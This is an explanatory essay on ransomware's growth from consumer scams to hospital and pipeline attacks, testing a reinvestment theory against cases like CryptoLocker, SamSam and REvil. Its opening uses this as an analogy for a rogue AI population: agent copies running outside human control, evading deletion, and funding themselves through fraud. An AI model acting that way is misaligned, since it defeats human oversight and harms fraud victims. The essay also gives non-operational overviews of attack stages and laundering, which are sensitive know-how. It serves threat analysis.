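# Ransomware's growth from consumer nuisance to infrastructure extortion, and what it suggests about a tolerated rogue AI population

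## What ransomware is and what the comparison with rogue AI claims

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files so the attacker can charge for the key. The word also refers to the business built on that software. The idea dates from 1989. According to TechTarget's *The history and evolution of ransomware attacks*, the biologist Joseph Popp mailed 20,000 infected floppy disks that year to people who had attended an AIDS conference. The program on the disks demanded $189, to be mailed to Panama, but Popp probably earned almost nothing.

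In 2013 the typical ransomware victim was still an individual asked to pay a few hundred dollars. In May 2021 attacks crippled the computers of Ireland's health service and caused the shutdown of the Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US east coast. A common explanation for this growth is that nobody managed to eliminate the gangs, so they kept earning money and spent it on specialists, ways into networks and better tools, which let them go after bigger victims.

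The same explanation could apply to a rogue AI population, meaning copies of AI agents that run outside any person's control and obtain their own money and computing power. Governments and companies might keep deleting copies without ever getting the last one. If income plus survival turned ransomware from a nuisance into a threat to hospitals and pipelines, then such a population might become more dangerous in the same way, however petty its first frauds, and tolerating it at a low level would be a mistake. This inference is unsupported if ransomware grew for some other reason, so the ransomware history needs checking before anyone relies on it.

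### One attack from start to finish

The usual arrangement today is ransomware-as-a-service. A core group, the operator, builds the software and runs the payment site. Other criminals, the affiliates, carry out the attacks and keep most of each ransom.

Most ransomware criminals take whatever access comes up rather than choosing a victim first, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. They scan the internet for unpatched devices, try common passwords, send phishing emails in bulk, or buy logins that other malware has stolen from people's browsers. Some buy access from an initial-access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the entry to others. The broker tests that a login works, checks that it leads into a company, looks up the company's size in commercial databases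 and advertises the access. The paper put the price in the thousands of dollars. The average has since fallen, from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to figures from the firm Darkweb IQ carried by The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

The affiliate now controls one machine and wants to control the whole network. The work is mostly manual. The affiliate installs a back door, steals an administrator's password, switches off the antivirus software, maps the network and moves from computer to computer, often with the same remote-access tools that the company's own technicians use. Much of the software is legitimate, including the favourite, Cobalt Strike, which is made for security testers. The survey article *Ransomware: Extortion Is My Business* (2025) says a campaign can last from a couple of hours to several months.

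The attacker then copies whatever looks sensitive before deleting the backups and locking the files. The theft makes double extortion possible, in which the attacker charges both for the key to the locked files and for not publishing the stolen copies. Some attackers now skip the locking. *Out of the Crypt*, from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that attackers encrypted files in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90% or higher.

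The program locks the files in layers. It first scrambles them with a fast cipher that uses the same key to lock and unlock. Leaving that key readable on the machine would let the victim recover the files without paying, so the program also generates a pair of keys for each victim, a public key that can only lock and a private key that can unlock. It locks the file key with the victim's public key, then locks the victim's private key with the attacker's public key. Only the attacker can undo that last layer. The ransom in effect buys one private key, which can't unlock another victim's files.

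A message on the screen typically sends the victim to a chat page to negotiate the ransom. The page is on Tor, a network that hides who is connecting to whom. Affiliates set the price by the size of the company and may use its stolen financial records to justify it, as Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis explain in *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022). Commodity ransomware, which is sent to anyone and demands a fixed, usually small ransom, needs no negotiation.

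A victim who pays buys cryptocurrency at an exchange and sends it to the gang's address. Bitcoin made up 97% of the payments in FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a US Treasury analysis of reports from financial institutions. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so payments can be traced unless the gang launders them. Oosthoek and colleagues found that ransomware services typically emptied the receiving address within minutes or hours. They sent the money mainly to mixers, which pool many people's coins to obscure their origin, and to exchanges that did not check customers' identities.

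*Ransomware* puts the affiliate's usual share of a ransom at about 70%. NCSC reported a smaller affiliate share, with operators taking about 45% until competition among them began to push that figure down. Brokers get far less for selling the entry. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that about $14 million went to brokers in 2025, against some $820 million in ransoms. Some gangs keep everything in-house and pay their attackers a salary plus commission. "The gang's income" is therefore often several people's income, and the largest share can go to a freelancer who may work for a different operator next month. Anyone arguing that the gangs reinvested their income has to specify whose money it was.

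### The reinvestment explanation in four links

Ransomware is an endemic threat, meaning that it persists at some level because efforts against it limit it but don't end it. In January 2021 police took down Emotet, a network of hijacked computers that supplied gangs with victims, but less than a year later it was sending malicious email again. A threat can persist without growing, though, as pickpocketing does.

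For growth the explanation needs reinvestment, which means spending income on more or better capacity to attack, as opposed to consuming or saving it. A boss who buys a villa has not reinvested, and neither has one who sits on a pile of Bitcoin. And the story has to end in escalation, a move to victims whose disruption harms many people. Spelled out, it makes four claims about any given gang:

1. Its income exceeds its running costs.
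2. The surplus goes back into the business.
3. The spending buys capacity that the gang lacked.
4. That capacity is what opens bigger targets.

Break any link and the explanation fails for that gang, even if the gang grew enormously rich.

Hardly anyone doubts that ransomware groups make more money than they spend. In a 2021 SC Media article, *After a lucrative year, what will ransomware groups do with newfound capital?*, Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike described ransomware operations as fairly cheap to run. James Chappell of Digital Shadows, another security firm, pointed out in the same article that criminals leave a trail when they move funds into their own pockets, which makes spending the money on the business more attractive.

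If attacks are cheap and many companies make ordinary mistakes, a rich gang can buy little that a poor gang doesn't already have. Meyers said gangs had traditionally spent their profits on more access to victims' networks, more support services and more inducements for affiliates. More recently, Computer Weekly reported the consultancy NCC's view that the gangs' financial success lets them offer recruits larger commissions. This reinvestment should produce more attacks, but not necessarily any on pipelines.

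Zero-days, software flaws that the maker does not yet know about, are a better candidate for capacity that only money can buy. An attacker must either find one through skilled research or pay for it. However, SC Media noted that the groups behind the most spectacular attacks had to drop their names and start again because they had drawn too much attention, so a well-funded gang might sensibly prefer a larger number of mid-sized victims. It would then have reinvested in new capacity without escalating.

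Revenue, the number of attacks and harm don't always rise together, so it is misleading to speak of "growth" without saying which is meant. The casino company MGM refused to pay its attackers and put its damages at over $100 million, according to Chainalysis, as quoted in ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. The city of Baltimore also refused to pay, in 2019, and spent $18.2 million on recovery, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Combating Ransomware* (2021). The attackers received nothing from either victim. In 2025, traced payments fell slightly while claimed attacks rose by half. A gang could also double its revenue by charging law firms more, with hardly anyone outside those firms noticing, so a case counts as escalation only if it harms many people.

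### Four rival explanations

Attackers may simply have learned what organisations would pay. The average ransom in figures from Coveware, a firm that negotiates with attackers, rose from under $6,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to about $234,000 two years later. Attackers could find out that a company would pay forty times as much just by asking for it.

Newcomers may have copied tactics that had worked. The Institute for Security and Technology recorded one major group stealing data to extort victims a second time at the start of 2020, and at least 17 others doing so by the end of the year.

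Cryptocurrency may have made large ransom payments easy. The NCSC attributes ransomware's shift towards larger organisations in 2018 partly to the huge growth in cryptocurrency's availability and legitimate trade.

States, chiefly Russia, may also have sheltered the gangs. The National Crime Agency thinks Russia's links with the Russian-language groups mostly amount to "tolerance of their activities".

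These explanations can all be true at once, alongside reinvestment, but they predict different things. If gangs grew by learning, their demands should rise while their tools and staff stay the same. If they grew by copying, groups with no previous earnings should reach large victims almost immediately. If cheap, liquid cryptocurrency drove the growth, rich and poor gangs should grow at about the same time. Shelter explains why gangs survive, but a sheltered gang could keep robbing households forever, so the move to larger victims needs another explanation. The cases that favour reinvestment over the other explanations are those where a gang tried or wanted to do something, couldn't, paid for the means, and then did it.

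### Where the evidence comes from

Cases that clean are hard to find, partly because criminals don't publish accounts. The available evidence consists of traced payments, reports from banks and victims, leaked chats and the gangs' own boasts, each of which is misleading in a different way.

Traced payments, or on-chain payments, are ransoms that analysts have identified on public cryptocurrency ledgers. The total is a lower bound, and it rises as analysts recognise more addresses. Chainalysis raised its figure for 2022 by 24% and its figure for 2024 from $813 million to $892 million. The first total for the latest year therefore makes the gangs' income look smaller than it was. The $820 million counted for 2025 is 8% below the revised figure for 2024 but slightly above the first one. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million.

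Averages are even less reliable, because they depend on which victims were counted. For 2024, the median payment was $12,738 in Chainalysis's tracing, $155,257 in FinCEN's bank reports and $2 million in a survey by the security company Sophos, whose respondents worked for organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Oosthoek and colleagues got $1,176 from an earlier collection in which 7,037 of 7,321 addresses belonged to Locky, a strain from 2016 and 2017 that took small sums from many people. Each figure may be correct for its own sample. A rising median is also weak evidence that gangs have moved to larger victims, since the median also rises when small victims stop paying.

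The bank reports miss anything institutions didn't notice or file, but they can also overcount because they include attempted transfers and repeat filings. FinCEN gives two totals for 2013 to 2021 in the same document, $2.4 billion and $1.56 billion, without reconciling them.

*Ransomware* cites an FBI estimate, made when police dismantled the NetWalker gang, that victims reported under 25% of incidents to the authorities. Those who do come forward often can't or won't say how the attacker got in. The European Union's cybersecurity agency studied 623 incidents and found no reported entry route for 594 of them. Access to a victim's network is one of the main things a gang can buy, so for most attacks outsiders can't tell whether purchased capacity played any part.

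Leaked chats come closest to showing how gangs make decisions about money, but it is easy to read too much into them. Rapid7's *2025 Ransomware* (2025) treats the Black Basta gang's internal messages, leaked in February 2025, as verification that ransomware groups spend their ransoms on zero-days. The messages are weaker evidence than that. In November 2023 a seller offered the gang a zero-day for $200,000, but Rapid7 could not establish that the gang bought it. The gang did buy a different exploit, for Juniper firewalls, which gave full control of the device where a freely available one gave only limited access. This shows a gang using money to gain a capacity it lacked, but it is a single purchase, and Rapid7 does not identify any victims the gang reached with it. Leaks also tend to come out of quarrels, so they over-represent gangs that were falling apart.

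The gangs' own claims are the least reliable source of data on attacks, but the easiest to count. Operators run leak sites where they name victims and post samples of stolen data. The NCSC notes that victims who paid do not appear there, so the sites undercount the attacks that earned money. The sites also exaggerate. Rapid7 found that the LockBit gang padded its site with old data and fake attacks after police had arrested suspected members, and that a supposedly revived gang called Babuk passed off other groups' stolen data as its own. Another gang, Cl0p, made 413 posts in the first quarter of 2025, most of them delayed releases from its exploitation of a single older flaw in file-transfer software. All of these distortions can affect figures for claimed attacks, including the 50% rise in 2025.

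## CryptoLocker and SamSam, and the move from households to organisations

CryptoLocker appeared in September 2013, infected about half a million computers and disappeared nine months later. SamSam appeared at the end of 2015 and attacked hospitals and city governments. Both are better documented than most ransomware, because investigators obtained CryptoLocker's database of keys and US prosecutors published dates for SamSam's attacks and for some of its operators' spending. Those dates make it possible to check whether the money came before the bigger victims.

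### CryptoLocker's business

The gang behind CryptoLocker had already made a lot of money robbing bank accounts. It ran Gameover Zeus, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control without the owners' knowledge), and used it to capture banking passwords and redirect wire transfers. The FBI estimated the losses at more than $100 million, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* (2014).

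Such a gang probably turned to small ransoms because they were less risky. The *CryptoLocker ransomware intelligence report* (2014) from Fox-IT, a security company that worked on the investigation, describes several bank-fraud groups moving to ransomware, click fraud and cryptocurrency mining around then because these were less dangerous. Delivery took little effort, since the gang already controlled the infected computers. But ransomware alerts the victim, and bank theft works only while the victim suspects nothing, so the gang installed CryptoLocker on only a small part of its network. That still produced 545,146 infections by May 2014, over 60% in the United States.

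CryptoLocker's encryption was sound, which was unusual for ransomware at the time. The gang kept the private keys on its own server, so victims could not recover their files without the gang's help.

The gang demanded the same ransom from every victim on a given day but kept adjusting the amount. Conti, Gangwal and Ruj (2018), in *On the Economic Significance of Ransomware Campaigns*, reconstructed the ransoms from victims' reports and the bitcoin ledger. The gang asked for two bitcoins in September 2013 and cut that in steps to 0.3 by late November as bitcoin's value climbed, so victims who paid promptly paid roughly $300 or $400 throughout. Victims could pay in bitcoin, but most used MoneyPak, a prepaid cash voucher. Fox-IT found that 1.3% of victims paid and put the total at around $3 million. The two figures are consistent, and imply about 7,100 payers at roughly $420 each.

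The gang also let victims who had missed the deadline pay late, at first for ten bitcoins and then for two. Of the 804 ransoms that Conti and colleagues identified, 123 were late payments. These averaged about $1,740, against $345 for the others, and brought in nearly half of the money. The gang could see from its own receipts that some victims would pay about five times the standard price.

Some of those victims may have been companies. Conti and colleagues describe the first CryptoLocker emails as fake customer complaints sent to business people, and say the Gameover Zeus botnet took over delivery only in October (Fox-IT says the botnet was the only route from the start). The Justice Department's *Assistant Attorney General Leslie R. Caldwell Announces Reward* also mentions companies "big and small" among the targets. CryptoLocker infected organisations and charged them the same ransom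 as households, though it is usually remembered as a household threat.

### Operation Tovar and the imitators

Police in more than ten countries moved against the gang from 30 May 2014 in Operation Tovar. US court orders let the FBI redirect the botnet's infected computers so that they contacted substitute servers for instructions instead of the gang's. Separately, police seized the servers that controlled CryptoLocker.

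The FireEye researcher Uttang Dawda told Krebs on Security (2014) that new infections had stopped. While trying to rebuild, the gang copied its private keys onto infrastructure belonging to Fox-IT. In August, Fox-IT and FireEye opened a website where victims could get their keys for free. Prosecutors charged Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian, with administering the botnet and later offered a reward for him, but did not catch him.

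Operation Tovar eliminated CryptoLocker but did not stop others from copying the idea. Grooten (2014), in *Researchers release CryptoLocker decryption tool*, noted that many copycats had already appeared by August, including one that attacked network storage devices. Some were poorly designed. CryptoDefense, for example, generated its keys on the victim's own computer and left a copy there.

Early versions of CryptoWall imitated CryptoLocker's appearance, and its makers distributed it through Cutwail, a spam botnet that had also sent CryptoLocker's emails. Conti and colleagues traced 3,730 CryptoWall ransoms, worth $2.2 million, paid between March 2014 and December 2015. The same method gives $449,275 for CryptoLocker, so CryptoWall took about five times as much in bitcoin payments. It may have taken ten times as much if another 715 payments of $1,500 to $10,000 were also ransoms.

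CryptoLocker is a poor fit for the reinvestment explanation. Its gang had access to far more money from bank fraud than it ever made from ransoms, yet it charged people a few hundred dollars. If a lack of money were what kept criminals from attacking hospitals and pipelines, this gang should have attacked them first. Ransomware then spread as others copied the method, with no sign that CryptoLocker's profits paid for any of it. However, the police shut the operation down after nine months, and nobody can know what the gang would have done with three more years of income.

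### The size of the early market

Two research teams measured early ransomware income by tracing bitcoin payments. Paquet-Clouston, Haslhofer and Dupont (2018), in *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem*, started from 7,222 addresses that victims, researchers and an anti-phishing group had linked to ransomware. They found more by looking for transactions that spent coins from a known address and another address together. The sender must hold the keys to both, so one known address can reveal the rest of a gang's wallet. They excluded payments made before each strain first appeared. To avoid counting the same ransom twice, they also left out the addresses where gangs pooled their takings. They found at least $12.8 million in payments for 35 strains from 2013 to mid-2017. Locky accounted for $7.8 million of this, and the top three strains together accounted for nearly nine-tenths.

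For *Tracking Ransomware End-to-end* (2018), Huang, Aliapoulios and colleagues infected their own test machines with Locky and another strain, Cerber, and read the payment addresses off the ransom notes. They sent a tiny amount of bitcoin to each address and watched where the gangs moved it. Any one of their 28 Locky payments would have led them to the same cluster of 7,093 addresses. They then kept only the payments that matched a known ransom price or a known pattern of moving money. This left 19,750 likely ransoms, paid by victims of five strains over 22 months, which totalled $16.3 million, or about $830 each.

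The two totals cover different gangs. Before filtering, both teams found nearly identical income for Locky. The main difference is Cerber, which earned $7.7 million in Huang and colleagues' count but is absent from the 15 highest earners in Paquet-Clouston and colleagues' study. Adding Cerber to the latter's total gives about $20 million. Brandom (2017), in *Ransomware Victims Have Paid Out More than $25 Million, Google Study Finds*, reported a somewhat higher early figure from the team that included Huang's co-authors.

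All of these figures are lower bounds, but they are still tiny compared with payments in 2025, when ransomware took in $12.8 million about every six days in traced payments alone. Income was also a bad guide to damage. WannaCry and NotPetya, the outbreaks that hit tens of thousands of organisations in 2017, collected only about $103,000 and $11,000, and ransom income did not drive either of them.

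### Why estimates for CryptoLocker differ so widely

For CryptoLocker alone, the published figures run from under half a million dollars to over forty million.

| Source | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Conti and colleagues | $449,275 | Bitcoin payments that match a known price and date |
| Paquet-Clouston and colleagues | $519,991 | Bitcoin received by one cluster of addresses |
| Huang and colleagues | $667,000 | Payments that match known ransoms, in two clusters |
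| Huang and colleagues | $2.05 million | All bitcoin received by those two clusters |
| Fox-IT | About $3 million | All forms of payment, including vouchers |
| Justice Department | Over $27 million | "One estimate" for the first two months |
| Conti and colleagues | $42.3 million | All bitcoin received by 956 linked addresses |

Most of the variation in estimates of the gang's income comes from MoneyPak vouchers, which don't appear on the bitcoin ledger. If Fox-IT's total is right, the ledger studies miss around four-fifths of that income.

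The choice of addresses also affects the estimates. Huang and colleagues merged two clusters, and the larger one first received money in March 2016, nearly two years after police had seized CryptoLocker's servers, so it probably didn't belong to the original operation. Without that cluster, their unfiltered figure would fall close to the others. They left CryptoLocker out of their $16.3 million total because they could explain only a third of its inflows.

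The dollar estimates also differ because they use exchange rates from different dates. Fox-IT counted 1,407 bitcoins and valued them at about $700,000, using the price in August 2014. Conti and colleagues counted practically the same coins, 1,404 in all, but valued them at $449,275, using the price on the day each victim paid.

The very large estimates of CryptoLocker's income most likely include money that had nothing to do with ransoms. The addresses Conti and colleagues linked to CryptoLocker received 133,046 bitcoins in all, roughly 95 times what the researchers could identify as ransom. The figure of $27 million in two months is also implausible. At $300 a ransom, it would require 90,000 payers, or one in six of everyone CryptoLocker infected in nine months, whereas Fox-IT found that 1.3% paid. *Can this exploit beat CryptoLocker?* (McCallion, 2014) repeats a separate ZDNet estimate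 of at least 41,928 bitcoins, which is thirty times the number Fox-IT counted.

Fox-IT's $3 million is the best of these estimates. It includes the voucher payments and seems to rest on the gang's own records, since Fox-IT also knew how many bitcoins the gang had demanded. But the BBC's *Cryptolocker victims to get files back for free* quotes Fox-IT analyst Michael Sandee admitting to "a bit of guesswork" over the exchange rate.

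### What the service model did and didn't change

Oosthoek and colleagues divided the ransom payments they collected into commodity ransomware and ransomware-as-a-service. Commodity strains received $5.5 million in 4,799 payments, a mean of about $1,150. Services received $95.7 million in 8,698 payments, a mean of about $11,000. The service arrangement did not necessarily cause this roughly tenfold difference in the average ransom.

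Few victims of ransomware services paid close to the $11,000 mean, which combines thousands of small ransoms from 2016 and 2017 with a much smaller number of very large ones, mostly from 2020 and 2021. Oosthoek and colleagues class Locky as a service, perhaps the earliest, and it accounts for roughly 7,000 of the 7,160 service addresses but only $8.1 million of the money. They don't give a separate count of Locky's payments, but if each of its addresses received at least one, its average ransom was at most about $1,150, the same as for commodity ransomware. The other services would then have received some $87.6 million in no more than about 1,700 payments, an average of over $50,000.

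(The sample is also lopsided. NetWalker alone supplied $26.7 million, and the researchers warn that they had unusually complete data on it.)

Damon McCoy of New York University, one of the researchers behind the figures Brandom reported, thought Locky's great advantage was separating the people who maintained the software from the people who infected machines. Locky spread through Necurs, another botnet, which according to *Exposing the inner workings of the ransomware economy* sent hundreds of millions of emails a day. On one day in March 2016, 198 victims probably paid the ransom.

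Cerber worked similarly. Huang and colleagues rented a server in Russia at an address that machines infected with Cerber reported to, and saw 118 partner codes, which probably correspond to affiliates. Three-quarters of the infected internet addresses they saw were residential.

The two biggest earners of the period were both ransomware services with millions of dollars, and both kept charging mostly small sums. The service model made ransomware larger without making it more dangerous to the public. Whatever pushed the average ransom above $50,000 came later or from elsewhere.

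### SamSam

SamSam was a much smaller business. According to the Justice Department's *Indictment* (2018), Faramarz Shahi Savandi and Mohammad Mehdi Shah Mansouri, two hackers living in Iran, wrote the first version in December 2015 and then attacked more than 200 organisations. They collected over $6 million in ransoms, and being locked out of their data cost the victims more than $30 million on top of that. No court has tested these allegations, but they are the most detailed account there is.

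The two men worked by hand, much as affiliates do today. They broke in through known flaws in common server software and launched SamSam on all of a victim's machines at once, usually outside office hours. Each victim got a private web page for negotiation, often with a countdown to the deletion of the decryption keys.

SamSam's operators also set a price for the whole network. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues report a demand of 1.7 bitcoins, then about $4,600, to unlock one machine, and up to 12 bitcoins, about $32,800, to unlock all of them. This was the main difference from CryptoLocker, whose operators could infect a company's computer but treated it like anyone's laptop. The Ryuk gang later used the same hands-on approach to seek much larger sums.

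The order of the attacks matters a great deal for the reinvestment question. Craig Carpenito, the US attorney for New Jersey, said in the Justice Department's *Two Iranian Men Indicted for Deploying Ransomware to Extort Hospitals* that the men started with a business in Mercer County and then moved on to major public entities and healthcare providers. RFE/RL's *U.S. Indicts Iranians For Multimillion-Dollar Ransomware Scheme* quotes Carpenito calling the scheme a "dangerous escalation of cybercrime". Both statements are fair. They suggest a gradual climb, however, and the dates in the indictment don't show one:

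- 11 January 2016: the business in Mercer County, New Jersey
- 5 February 2016: Hollywood Presbyterian Medical Center, Los Angeles
- 27 March 2016: MedStar Health, which ran ten hospitals around Washington and Baltimore
- May to July 2016: Kansas Heart Hospital, the University of Calgary and Nebraska Orthopedic Hospital
- 25 April 2017: the city of Newark
- January and February 2018: Allscripts, which supplied record systems to healthcare providers, and Colorado's transport department
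- 22 March 2018: the city of Atlanta
- July and September 2018: the laboratory company LabCorp and the Port of San Diego

Press accounts disagree about which ransomware struck Hollywood Presbyterian, but prosecutors list the hospital as a SamSam victim, hit 25 days after the first attack in the indictment. Even if that attribution is wrong, SamSam hit MedStar's ten hospitals within eleven weeks of that first attack.

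### Whether SamSam's income opened the bigger targets

SamSam certainly made more than it cost. Its expenses were two people's time, some rented servers and some purchased logins, against $6 million.

The men put some of that income back into attacks. They paid for one rented server in Europe on 15 May 2016 and another on 19 May, and used both to help hide their identities when they attacked the University of Calgary a week later. *SamSam Ransomware*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says tools found on victims' networks indicated that the attackers had also bought several stolen logins on darknet markets. The logins were for Remote Desktop Protocol, the Windows feature for operating a computer from elsewhere. Secureworks' *SamSam ransomware campaigns* also reports signs of bought access and third-party tools.

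The purchased logins are the best evidence for reinvestment in this case, because they may have made the attacks faster. Early on, the men often spent weeks inside a network before locking it. By 2018 they sometimes locked one within hours of breaking in, and the FBI found that they could infect a network within hours of buying a login. But practice and better software could also explain the improvement. The men wrote the refined versions they released in June and October 2017 themselves. Ransom income arguably paid for their time while they did so, which would count as modest reinvestment.

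The SamSam attackers hit the hospital operators Hollywood Presbyterian and MedStar before either server rental in the indictment, using skills they had from the start. After two and a half years of earnings, they were still getting in by simple methods. IC3's *Cyber Actors Increasingly Exploit The Remote Desktop Protocol to Conduct Malicious Activity*, an FBI notice, describes SamSam attackers entering a healthcare company in July 2018 by guessing passwords until one worked, then encrypting thousands of machines. The company was probably LabCorp, the only victim the indictment lists for that month.

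Atlanta, with more than 480,000 residents, was a bigger target than any one hospital, and the attack on it came after two years of income, which could support the reinvestment explanation. But there is no sign that the men tried a large city earlier and failed, or that they bought something that made the Atlanta attack possible. Their earlier attack on a chain of ten hospitals also already met the standard of harm to many people.

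Comparing gangs also suggests that money was not what allowed them to attack large victims. Locky had received $7.8 million by mid-2017 and went on taking small ransoms, while SamSam was crippling hospitals despite having received much less, about $600,000 in the same study (another team found $1.9 million).

Learning explains SamSam better. The attackers seem to have learned, without needing any capital, that an organisation whose network is down will pay far more than a person who has lost some photographs. On 15 May 2016 they searched for and looked over the website of Kansas Heart Hospital, and three days later they attacked the hospital. Others were also learning what to charge. By early 2017 a strain called Spora set each ransom partly by the estimated value of the victim's files.

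Cryptocurrency and a safe location also helped SamSam's operators, and neither advantage depended on previous ransoms. Huang and colleagues point out that the companies behind prepaid vouchers were subject to local law, could be forced to reverse payments and served only some countries. Two men in Iran would have struggled to collect five-figure sums from American hospitals with vouchers. Bitcoin solved that problem, and living in Iran kept them away from US police.

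There is little evidence of how the men used the rest of the proceeds. They agreed in February 2016 to divide the ransoms equally. From July they had exchangers turn bitcoin into Iranian rial and deposit it in accounts they controlled. Cleary Gottlieb's *OFAC Lists Digital Currency Addresses for First Time, Releases New Guidance* (2018) describes the US Treasury's later sanctions against two of these exchangers, Ali Khorashadizadeh and Mohammad Ghorbaniyan. Equal shares paid into personal accounts look more like personal income than a fund for further attacks, but prosecutors did not need to prove what the men bought, and the men may have spent some of the money on hacking.

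The ledger is even less help with the other gangs. Once someone has changed bitcoin into ordinary money, the ledger doesn't show whether they spent it on a programmer's salary or a new car. Huang and colleagues followed $3.2 million of Locky's money to BTC-e, a Russian-run exchange. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues could identify the owners of 163 addresses where gangs collected their money, and found 86 at exchanges, 47 at gambling sites and 12 at mixers.

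## GandCrab, REvil and the brokers who sell access to networks

The two men behind SamSam wrote their own software and did their own break-ins, which limited how many victims they could attack. GandCrab, a ransomware service that opened in January 2018, let other criminals do the break-ins. Customers signed up on its online platform, received a custom build of the software and spread it by email or with exploit kits, tools that attack the browsers of people visiting a web page. GandCrab had many customers, according to Computing's *GandCrab ransomware group announces 'well-deserved retirement'*. ZDNet's *GandCrab ransomware operation says it's shutting down* reports that GandCrab's author took a small commission on each ransom and the customer who had infected the victim kept the rest.

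### Why commissions attract skilled intruders

An operator who pays affiliates a commission needs very little money to recruit them, because they get their share only when a victim pays. A new gang with no savings can therefore offer the same percentage as a rich one. Affiliates don't have to write ransomware or build a payment site, and Oosthoek and colleagues conclude that an affiliate can attack at nearly zero cost.

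REvil, a later service, gave affiliates 70–80% of each ransom, and its developers kept the rest. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) checked such figures against the bitcoin ledger by following ransoms through up to three transactions and looking for splits into round percentages. Affiliates usually got the larger part, and their share tended to rise with the size of the ransom. The pattern was less regular for the gangs Conti and NetWalker, whose operators often seemed to keep more. For NetWalker, this is hard to reconcile with other reports, which put the affiliate's share at 80–90%.

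These terms are very good for someone who can already break into company networks. At 75%, a single $1 million ransom pays the affiliate $750,000. If the percentage also rises with the ransom, the affiliate has a second reason to target large companies. That could move a whole gang towards bigger victims even if no one reinvested earlier ransoms.

The gangs that earned the most used affiliates. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (2023) traced $115.5 million to ransomware, and its top four earners were NetWalker, Conti, REvil and DarkSide. The paper argues that outsourcing the break-ins let gangs reach more victims. That is plausible, but success probably also attracted affiliates, and the ranking can't separate the two effects.

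### GandCrab's retirement

At the end of May 2019, GandCrab's operators announced that they were quitting. They posted the message on Exploit, the criminal forum where they had recruited many of their distributors, and KrebsOnSecurity (2019) quoted it. They claimed that people working with them had earned over $2 billion in a year. They said they had earned more than $150 million themselves, cashed it out and "invested in various legal projects, both online and offline ones".

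The operators' figures are inconsistent. They gave the project's average income as $2.5 million a week, or $130 million a year, which is roughly what they claimed as their own share and far less than $2 billion. A total of $2 billion would also be almost twice what Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs combined in 2023. Security Affairs' *GandCrab operators are shutting down their operations* quotes the news site BleepingComputer, which thought the operators had probably made many millions but called the $2 billion "very likely to be untrue".

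If the operators did put their surplus into legal projects, as they claimed, that counts against the reinvestment explanation, because the money left ransomware. But they were criminals posting on a recruiting forum, and had good reason to make the business sound like a way to retire comfortably.

Free tools for unlocking victims' files had been appearing, and Threatpost's *GandCrab Ransomware Shutters Its Operations* suggested that these might also have contributed to the operators' decision to stop. The operators urged victims to pay quickly, warning that they would delete the victims' private keys. INCIBE's *Joint operation before the closure of GandCrab ransomware* (2019) recounts how the security company Bitdefender, Europol, the FBI and other agencies got control of GandCrab's server before the operators shut it down, and downloaded the keys. Bitdefender then published another free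 tool.

GandCrab's operators may not have retired. REvil, also known as Sodinokibi, had appeared that April with code that resembled GandCrab's, and many researchers regard it as GandCrab's successor. If the same people ran both, they brought their skills and contacts with them. They may also have brought money, but the similar code isn't evidence of that.

### REvil's million-dollar deposit

REvil was more selective than GandCrab about whom it worked with. Its operators vetted and interviewed applicants and preferred people experienced in penetration testing, the legitimate trade of breaking into a company's network to find its weaknesses. CPO Magazine reported that they also invited people who had these skills but couldn't find a job.

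On 28 September 2020 REvil's operators announced that they had deposited 99 bitcoins, worth about $1 million, on a Russian-language hacking forum. The amount and date are well supported, since Abrams, in *REvil ransomware deposits $1 million in hacker recruitment drive*, and Paganini (2020), in *REvil ransomware operators are recruiting new affiliates*, both reported the announcement that day. Paganini explains that some forums let members keep money on deposit and spend it on illegal goods and services from other members.

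Accounts differ on what the deposit was for. Sophos' *Where do all those cybercrime payments go* treats it as an advance payment, already committed to successful applicants, that REvil could not get back. The gang's spokesman, "Unknown", described it more as an advertisement, meant, according to ITPro's *REvil hacking group says it has made more than $100m*, to show how profitable ransomware was and attract "new blood". A criminal can't sue a partner who keeps the whole ransom, so visible money may have reassured applicants more than a promised percentage could.

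Either way, this is the most direct case so far of a gang using ransom money to recruit people. Less than two months later, REvil also bought the source code of KPOT, a password-stealing program, in an online auction (Bisson, 2021). Attackers often use stolen passwords to get into networks, so this purchase was also an investment in attacking.

The dates only weakly support the idea that the spending opened up bigger targets. REvil had already hit Travelex, a large currency-exchange company, at the end of 2019, nine months before the deposit. Unknown claimed that the break-in took three minutes and used a flaw in Travelex's remote-access software that the company had left unpatched for months after a fix came out. In June 2021, after the deposit, the meat processor JBS paid REvil $11 million, the largest single payment in Oosthoek and colleagues' data. The new recruits may have made it possible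 to attack a bigger target like JBS, but the payment data can't show who broke in or whether that person had joined because of the deposit.

The deposit was also small, about 1% of the more than $100 million a year that Unknown claimed REvil earned. Oosthoek and colleagues traced only $12.1 million to the gang over its whole existence, and about $11 million of that was the JBS payment. Their data are therefore weak evidence for or against Unknown's claim.

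### Maze and double extortion

While recruiting intruders, REvil also looked for ways to charge for stolen files. In June 2020 it auctioned three databases and over 22,000 files from an agricultural company, with bids starting at $50,000. This built on a tactic that another gang, Maze, had made famous a few months earlier.

In November 2019 the Maze gang stole files from Allied Universal, an American security-staffing company, before locking the company's computers. When Allied Universal missed the payment deadline, the gang published some of the files. The following month it opened a website that named victims who had not paid.

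Double extortion addresses the main weakness of locking files, which is that a victim with good backups can restore the files and refuse to pay. Oosthoek and colleagues describe backups as the conventional defence against earlier ransomware. Backups don't protect a company when a gang has copied its contracts and medical records and threatens to publish them. Paying offers little protection either, because the victim has only the gang's word that it will delete its copies, and experts interviewed by The Record said criminals often break such promises.

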